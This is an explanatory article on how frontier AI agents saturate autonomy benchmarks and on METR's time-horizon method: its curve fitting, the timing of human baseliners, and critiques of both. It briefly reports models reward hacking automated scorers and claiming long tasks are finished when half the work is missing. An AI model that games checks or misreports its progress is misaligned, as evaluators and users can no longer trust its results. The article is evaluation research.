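# Why frontier AI models are saturating autonomy benchmarks, and what that does to task-length measures of capability

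## How autonomous work is tested, and what it means for a test to saturate

An AI agent is a language model running inside a software loop that lets it act as well as answer. The model reads a goal and picks an action, such as running a program or opening a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks its next action, until it finishes or runs out of time. Evaluators measure how much work an agent can do alone with agentic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that each take many steps with tools. During 2026 the strongest models reached the point of solving nearly every task in several of the best-known benchmarks, which is called saturation. Evaluators can no longer use a saturated benchmark's scores to tell strong models from stronger ones, or to put an upper limit on what any of them can do.

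Much of the evidence comes from three organisations. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to see whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is part of the British government's science and technology department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe. Epoch AI is a research group that collects results from many benchmarks, including METR's, and studies the trends across them.

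By late 2026, saturation had reached the hardest tests these evaluators had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. On 1 December, Britain's AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had beaten its most difficult simulated network in every completed run. Models were still weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

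### How an agentic benchmark runs

A task has a defined starting point and a check for whether the work is done. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a METR task that involves speeding up a Python program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip, without breaking anything the program already does. Human programmers need about eight hours for it. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the last one.

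The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, executes the commands, feeds back the results and selects what to keep in the limited text the model can work from. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, but that past some point a more elaborate scaffold makes results worse. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then runs the separate, larger set used for the score.

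Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. These limits affect how well a model does. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models at different computing budgets. Their performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, so each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same improvement, and the researchers saw no plateau. A model that fails with a small budget might succeed with a large one, so a failure shows only that the model did not complete the task with the resources it was given.

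Evaluators also repeat every task, because a model's output varies from run to run. METR launches six independent runs per task. In its tests of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single run of each task could not have shown which tasks the agent completed reliably and which it completed only some of the time.

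When the agent finishes, most agentic benchmarks score it automatically, using a program that inspects what the agent left behind, for instance by running tests on its code. This takes little human labor and treats every model alike, but the program checks only what its author thought of. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a model that failed an evaluation as written because it found a better solution for the user than the one the designers expected. Scorers can also pass work that should fail. Chen and colleagues cite τ-bench, a test of agents that deal with users under a company's rules, whose scorer counted empty responses as successes. A model may also get a passing score by a route the designer never intended, which is known as reward hacking. METR searches its runs for this with language models and keywords, and several people then review whatever the search flags.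 Because such runs also need restarts and repairs, one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two.

The need for automatic scoring also limits which tasks go into a benchmark. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI points out in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that automatic checking also makes programming and mathematics natural targets for training, so progress may be faster there than elsewhere.

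### From questions to long tasks

Early tests of language models were examinations. The most cited, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law, and random guessing scores 25%. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, and at about that point companies stopped reporting the score. Researchers wrote harder examinations to replace it, but these still consist of separate questions, and much of what goes wrong in long work happens between steps. Chen and colleagues describe models that can solve research-level problems in one pass but, given a job of several hours, lose track of an earlier decision or report the work as finished when half of it is missing.

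Length alone makes a task harder, because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent has an independent probability ε of making a fatal error at each step, its chance of finishing a task of *n* steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, it finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat this as a baseline for comparison, since real agents depart from it. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. That pattern looks more like occasional collapse than steady decay, and only a test with long runs could have revealed it.

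Another weakness of exams is that their percentages do not share a scale. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 successor to MMLU, is harder than MMLU, but nobody can say by how much. METR instead grades each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It uses these times to compute a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Few others have done the same. Chen and colleagues checked about fifteen well-known agentic benchmarks and found a clear account of human time at each level of difficulty in only one, GAIA. They found none at all in the papers that introduced SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used.

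### What a saturated test no longer measures

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores cannot be reliably told apart statistically and are close to the highest that seems reachable. If the top scores cluster well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model may yet score higher. The definition does not depend on matching human performance, because two models can both outscore people and still differ clearly from each other.

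To put a number on this they take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would tend to produce:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0, when the models' scores are clearly separated, to 1, when their ranking could be due to chance. Of 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

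Akhtar and colleagues' work is good evidence about which tests are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that "nearly half" have saturated, because the index they use depends on how they count a test's questions. They calculate the standard error from the square root of the true number of questions, to keep a few enormous tests from dominating. Suppose the leading model scores 94% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth model scores 90%. Counted as 20 questions, the benchmark has an index of about 0.80, which they class as high. Counted as 400, it has an index of about 0.01, and the two models are distinguishable by the usual 95% standard. When they redid their analysis with the full counts, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though most of the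 others moved to a neighbouring band.

The index also covers only one of the two things that evaluators lose, the ability to rank models. They also lose the upper bound on a model's ability. If a model fails a sound task despite having good tools and plenty of budget, evaluators learn that its ability stops short of that task, but if it succeeds, they learn only that its ability reaches at least that far. A useful test therefore needs tasks the model can't do as well as tasks it can. When a model solves the hardest tasks, evaluators can't put an upper bound on its ability. On METR's scale, the uncertainty around the estimate then widens, whereas an ordinary percentage score would just approach its maximum.

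METR (2026) ran into this in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model still made mistakes and sometimes misread subtle instructions, but METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model with those tasks and would need to build harder ones. METR did judge that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on how well the results fitted the existing trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

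A test can stop ranking models but still show the limits of their ability, or the reverse. If five models all score 60%, evaluators cannot rank them by score, but the 40% of tasks they fail still show what they cannot do, provided those tasks are sound. If one model scores 85% and another 95%, the second is probably better, but it fails too few tasks for evaluators to tell where its ability ends.

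A business choosing which model to buy mostly needs to know how the models rank. A safety evaluator needs to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as breaking into a defended network, regardless of its rank. The argument that it can't is roughly that the dangerous act is at least as hard as a certain task, and the model fails that task even under generous conditions. Developers have based release decisions on such inability arguments. If the model passes the task, the argument no longer works, however carefully the evaluator has shown that the dangerous act is at least as hard.

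A model that saturates these tests is not necessarily dangerous. METR stresses that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear goals and no other people involved, and that agents do worse as tasks get messier. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that the company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, but that such tests cover only "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". Armadin is in the testing business, so Slater has an interest in saying this, but the point holds regardless. A model that has beaten every test of staged break-ins may or may not be able to break into a real bank, and people can no longer use the scores to tell which.

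### True and false ceilings

Scores can stop rising because models have solved nearly every sound task in the set (a true ceiling) or because the remaining tasks are broken or ambiguous (a false ceiling), which keeps the highest honest score below 100%. MMLU has a false ceiling because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Lee notes that this puts the practical maximum near 93%, and the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. A score of 92% therefore leaves almost no room for improvement. A score of 98% would be suspicious, since the model would have to match errors in the answer key, most likely because the key was in its training data.

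The gap can be far larger. On AndroidControl, a test of agents that operate a phone, the best agents levelled off at around 60%. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that attributed this to ambiguities and factual errors in the test. Reading the other 40% as tasks agents could not do would mistake the test's errors for a limit on the agents. Lax scoring causes the opposite problem, making a test look saturated when models have not mastered its content. Chen and colleagues report that flaws in tasks and scoring can put results on agentic benchmarks off by as much as 100% in relative terms, in either direction.

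To tell the two kinds of ceiling apart, evaluators have to examine each remaining failure. A human baseline, which is a timed attempt by a paid expert, helps a great deal because a task must be possible if someone with the same instructions and tools has completed it and passed the scoring. METR has successful human attempts for most of its tasks but relies on estimates or its own quality checks for some. There is often reason to suspect a false ceiling in other benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, from wrong answers to leaked test items, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

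Faulty tasks matter little while models are weak, because the models would have failed them anyway. Suppose that 5 tasks in a set of 100 are impossible. When a model scores 50%, those tasks account for 5 of its 50 failures, and the other 45 still reflect its limits. When a later model scores 93%, they account for 5 of its 7 failures.

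## How METR turns successes and failures into a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon and computed it for models released since 2019. The horizon is the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the model runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts.

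### The tasks and the people who time them

METR built the scale from three sets of tasks. The shortest are 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list that includes "credentials.txt". A larger set, HCAST, has tasks that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then writing a script to do it, takes 56. RE-Bench adds a handful of eight-hour research problems, such as repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words. In January, METR enlarged the original suite from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and named the new version TH1.1 (METR, 2026).

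METR measures how long a task takes humans by timing professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays them by the hour with bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The longer tasks were hard for people, who succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench.

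METR discards people's failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* completion times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. This keeps one very slow worker from dominating the result. On RE-Bench, everyone gets about eight hours, so METR instead fixes the human time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score people reached.

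For many tasks, METR has no usable timing, sometimes because nobody succeeded and sometimes because nobody tried, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on such estimates. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and these tasks matter most for the strongest models.

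### Fitting the curve

A model attempts each task about six times, and METR counts its successes after checking for reward hacking and for runs that ran short of tokens. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so they are a poor substitute for extra tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, a model would pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%.

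METR then fits a curve for each model that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

logit *p* = α − β·log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the task's human time and *p* is the model's probability of success. The logit of *p*, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by β. Together, α and β determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so that many versions of a crossword puzzle do not count as many separate tests.

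The 50% horizon follows directly. When *p* is one half, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0, so α = β·log₂(*t*), and

*t*₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

For any other success rate, the corresponding task length is

*t*ₚ = *t*₅₀ × 2^(−logit(*p*)/β)

Suppose a model has α = 2.4 and β = 0.6, with time in hours. Its 50% horizon is 2^(2.4/0.6) = 2⁴ = 16 hours. The curve gives it a 65% chance on an eight-hour task and a 35% chance on a 32-hour one. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

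| Success rate | Odds | Doublings below 16 hours | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4.9 | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7.7 | 5 minutes |

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 212 days. They calculated a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days from 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs.

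### Reliability above 50%

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected that no ceiling is near if one demands high reliability. The table shows why someone might think so, since a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of only half an hour at 95%, and METR's tasks extend to about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real models, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, the horizon was 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. METR (2026), a statement of limitations that Thomas Kwa wrote in January, accepts the practical point that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

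METR says it can't measure such horizons with anything like its present tasks. For a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail about three of 300 tasks, but it would have a 74% chance of failing none of 30. Most of the tasks would have to be very short, because models succeed that often only on very short tasks, and METR finds these harder to design and time. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

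So the bottom rows of the table are extrapolations from a formula, and nobody has built a test to check them. Marcus is right that a model can exhaust METR's tasks at the 50% level and still be too unreliable for much work. For a safety evaluator, though, a model that breaks into a network on half its attempts is already dangerous. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If so, the 99% horizon in the example would reach 16 hours after 7.7 more doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months per doubling.

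Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry changed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the new results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Under METR's formula, a strong model should almost never fail a trivial task. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

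Analysts disagree even about whether METR's 80% horizons are too short or too long. Most of Barry's alternative curves gave recent models longer 80% horizons, up to twice as long as METR's. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty.

People also fail at some tasks, so it is unclear what success rate a model should have to reach. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed percentage with a human baseline and looks for the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human baseliners. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. However, the comparison with people depends on why they failed. Kwa and colleagues saw some baseliners give up on tasks that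 seemed within their ability, which would make the models look better by comparison.

### Whose hours the scale measures

The same task can take one skilled person many times longer than another. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors five real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

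At those ratios, someone who knows the code could do 16 hours of a newcomer's work in one to three hours. Five problems are too few to establish the ratio precisely, and the gap is probably smaller on most of METR's tasks, which are designed to need little background. Still, anyone who reads a 16-hour horizon as two days of an experienced employee's work is likely to overestimate the model.

Task length also leaves out much of what people mean by difficulty. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan (2026) pointed out to Rein, a METR researcher, that multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, although far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and hopes that length captures something closer to the number of actions a task requires. He called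 the idea speculative, and METR's tasks don't cleanly separate expertise from the number of actions. One task, an attack on a modified version of an old cryptographic function, depends more on knowing the right published methods than on carrying out many steps.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the harshest criticism of the human completion times. METR found most of its 140 HCAST baseliners through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that it got about three successful timings per task. Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so slower workers earned more, and concludes that the times are inflated and the graph cannot be fixed.

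The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the objection that hourly pay encouraged slow work is weaker than it looks. The fastest person on a task earned a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. If three equally skilled people compete, each can expect a third of that bonus, so someone who gave up on winning would have to stretch the job by about a third to break even. Slower workers with no hope of winning still had a reason to take their time. METR's published comparison with its own maintainers is much better evidence that the times are inflated.

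### Work unlike METR's tasks

Models' horizons vary with the kind of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. In January, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. For some tasks, no sensible horizon can be computed. On SWE-Lancer, a set of priced software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price ought to be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa wrote that it was still unclear why it did not predict success.

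Real software work also tends to be messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work awkward, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict, but we can't tell from these data whether the penalty keeps growing for tasks that score above 8.

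Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues instead emphasize that success rates on tasks under an hour had risen by about 40 percentage points since early 2023 in both the cleaner and the messier half. This suggests that messiness lowers models' success rates without slowing their improvement, at least within the narrow range of messiness that METR could test.

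Automatic scoring makes the tasks even cleaner, because a program checks the result and nobody has to use it afterward. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A software engineer's blog post, *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, cites a METR follow-up on SWE-bench in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of those changes broke other code or did not really fix the bug.

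Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Witkin matched 35 of the original suite's 46 HCAST families to METR's records and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Barry's note for METR reports a partial check that excluded the 34 of 228 tasks that, by METR's count, have both public statements and public solutions. This changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere, so Barry suspected that its high scores were legitimate and that the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

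### Errors in the human times

Human times are noisy even when METR measures them. Barry estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Some guesses are plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data put the easy version of a task the contributor wrote at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

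This kind of noise tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. The longest entries in any noisy list are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, and a strong model's horizon depends on those entries. Barry's rough correction would cut the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though the simulations behind it varied widely.

Discarding failed attempts has the opposite effect, lowering the estimate of how long a task takes. Someone who fails after five hours would have needed more than five hours to finish, if they could do it at all. METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

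*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, although Witkin had expected enormous uncertainty in the baselines. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's baseliners as a group were too slow or too fast by the typical gap between one person and another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 16-hour horizon could then be 7 hours or 37, and METR could not detect the error by resampling its own tasks.

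Doubling times, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A uniform error doesn't affect them, because if every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length does change the trend, but not by much over a long period. Going from one minute to 16 hours takes about ten doublings. If METR's 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, the same progress is about nine doublings, and the doubling time is 11% longer.

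Over a short period the same mistake could be serious. A rise from 4 hours to 16 is two doublings. If the 16 hours should be 8, there was only one doubling, and the true doubling time is twice the measured one. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times. METR also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models' horizons fell that year, as the pseudonymous writer shash42 points out in *How to game the METR plot*. The evidence for the trend since 2019 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any recent change in its pace.

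ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and might affect even the long-term trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check. *WeirdML time horizons* offers some reassurance because its estimate doesn't use METR's baseliners. It uses language models' predictions of how long people would need for a different set of machine-learning tasks, and finds a doubling time of about five months. It describes the trend as reliable but not the horizons themselves, because the predicted human times seem far too high.

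### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

A steady doubling time amounts to steady progress only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. METR builds this assumption into its formula, in which every doubling costs the model β in log-odds, whether it is from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian tested it by replacing log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve, or spline, whose shape they learned from 26 models' results:

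logit *p* = α − β·*f*(log₂ *t*)

Each model has its own α, but all models share β and the curve *f*, which can bend but never decrease. If METR's assumption held, *f* would be a straight line. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was little harder for models than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. The flexible curve also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 scores used.

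Part of the flat stretch may come from the time people spend reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin quotes a METR review of 50 recordings, which found that these activities often took between a quarter and three-quarters of people's time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. This would lengthen the human time without making the task much harder for a model.

The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, and moves some of their horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their models' α values, which measure ability without reference to human time, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (*R*² = 0.996). So METR's graph is a good record of how much more able models have become on these tasks, even where the hours and minutes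 on its axis are misleading.

METR warned in a January statement that doubling a model's time horizon does not double how much work people can hand over to it. Even if the model needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where METR's present suite ends. The curve might flatten again, which would make horizons jump from days to weeks with little real improvement. It might also steepen, which would make horizons stall while models keep getting better. An analyst using METR's formula alone would see only the jump or the stall.

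## METR's 228-task suite reaches its limit, January to May 2026

METR began 2026 with too few long tasks. Its highest published time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. In METR's January statement of limitations, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A week later METR released a larger suite, TH1.1, which narrowed the interval. Three weeks after that, it published a newer model's result, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours.

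### What the January enlargement changed

TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scorer had errors or models could easily pass by reward hacking. The changes brought the total to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. But METR had measured human times for only five of these long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite.

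The additions still made the results for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the old suite to 2.3 times with TH1.1.

With the new tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had switched to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, at the same time, but running the same tasks on both systems showed that the switch explained little of the change. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

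TH1.1 lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made recent progress look faster. From 2023 onward, the horizon doubled every 131 days on TH1.1 and every 165 days on the old suite, though the two figures are based on slightly different sets of models. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on both versions.

### Three estimates in eleven weeks

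Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 20 February, METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. That was still twice the horizon of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months before Opus 4.6.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the raw results behind this estimate. METR's data had 19 software engineering tasks that take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally but abandoned a seven-week-old forecast because of these task results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

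METR tested the next model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, during a limited period in March and published a higher estimate on 8 May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the estimate was "at least" 16 hours, which METR placed at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR also warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

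| Model | Published | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 3 March | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
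| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 8 May | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 |

### Why the interval widens near the top

A suite measures a model's horizon best when it has many tasks of about that length. The model then passes roughly half of them, and each result moves the estimate only a little. When a model passes nearly every task, a small difference in its score corresponds to a large difference in its estimated horizon.

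Take METR's curve with a slope of β = 0.6. A model with a 20-hour horizon would pass about 80% of four-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon would pass about 93%. One horizon is four times the other, but on 40 such tasks the two models would differ by only about five passes. Working backward from the number of passes gives the horizon that the curve implies:

| Four-hour tasks passed, out of 40 | Implied 50% horizon |
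|---|---|
| 20 | 4 hours |
| 21 | 4.5 hours |
| 32 | 20 hours |
| 33 | 24 hours |
| 37 | 73 hours |
| 38 | 120 hours |
| 40 | no finite value |

Passing one more task lengthens a 4-hour horizon by 12% and a 73-hour horizon by 65%. A model that passes all 40 tasks has no finite horizon under the formula, because a longer horizon always fits a perfect score slightly better.

The same effect appears in the standard error. Suppose that a model attempts *n* tasks of equal length, that the results are independent and that β is known. If *p* is the model's success rate, the standard error of its horizon, counted in doublings, is roughly

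SE = 1 / (β√(*n* *p*(1 − *p*)))

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.065 at 93%. With 40 tasks and β = 0.6, the 95% interval extends about a factor of two in each direction at 50%, and about a factor of four at 93%. Without longer tasks, METR would need nearly four times as many tasks at 93% to match the precision at 50%.

Longer tasks would work better, since a strong model would fail more of them, but TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. If a model passes three of the five, the 95% interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from about 15% to about 95%. If all five took exactly 16 hours, those rates would imply horizons of about 2 hours and 480 hours. Running each task six times helps very little, because a model usually gets the same result each time.

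METR's published intervals are narrower than this because the curve also uses results from shorter tasks. Those results make a very short horizon implausible but are much weaker evidence against a very long one. The corrected interval for Opus 4.6 is therefore lopsided, extending from a factor of 2.3 below the estimate to a factor of 5.5 above it.

METR computes the interval by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. If a draw leaves out several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the horizon rises sharply. Few draws lower it as much, because there are enough shorter tasks.

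TH1.1 contains no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the upper limits for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both come from extending the formula past the data. The narrower interval for Mythos Preview therefore doesn't show that METR measured it better. METR reported "at least" 16 hours because it declined to give precise estimates above the length at which its tasks become sparse. The figure is not a statistical minimum, since the interval starts at 8.5 hours.

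### Small choices with large effects

The mistake that METR fixed in March was in its regularization, a penalty added to a statistical fit to discourage extreme values. METR's program penalized steep slopes, which made every model's curve a little too shallow. This apparently minor setting can make a large difference at the top of the scale.

How much this changes the horizon depends on where a model's results lie. If a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks, METR has to extend the curve to the task length where it falls to 50%, which is 20 hours with β = 0.6 and 27 hours with a shallower slope of 0.5. If the model passes half of the four-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours with either slope. In METR's March note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

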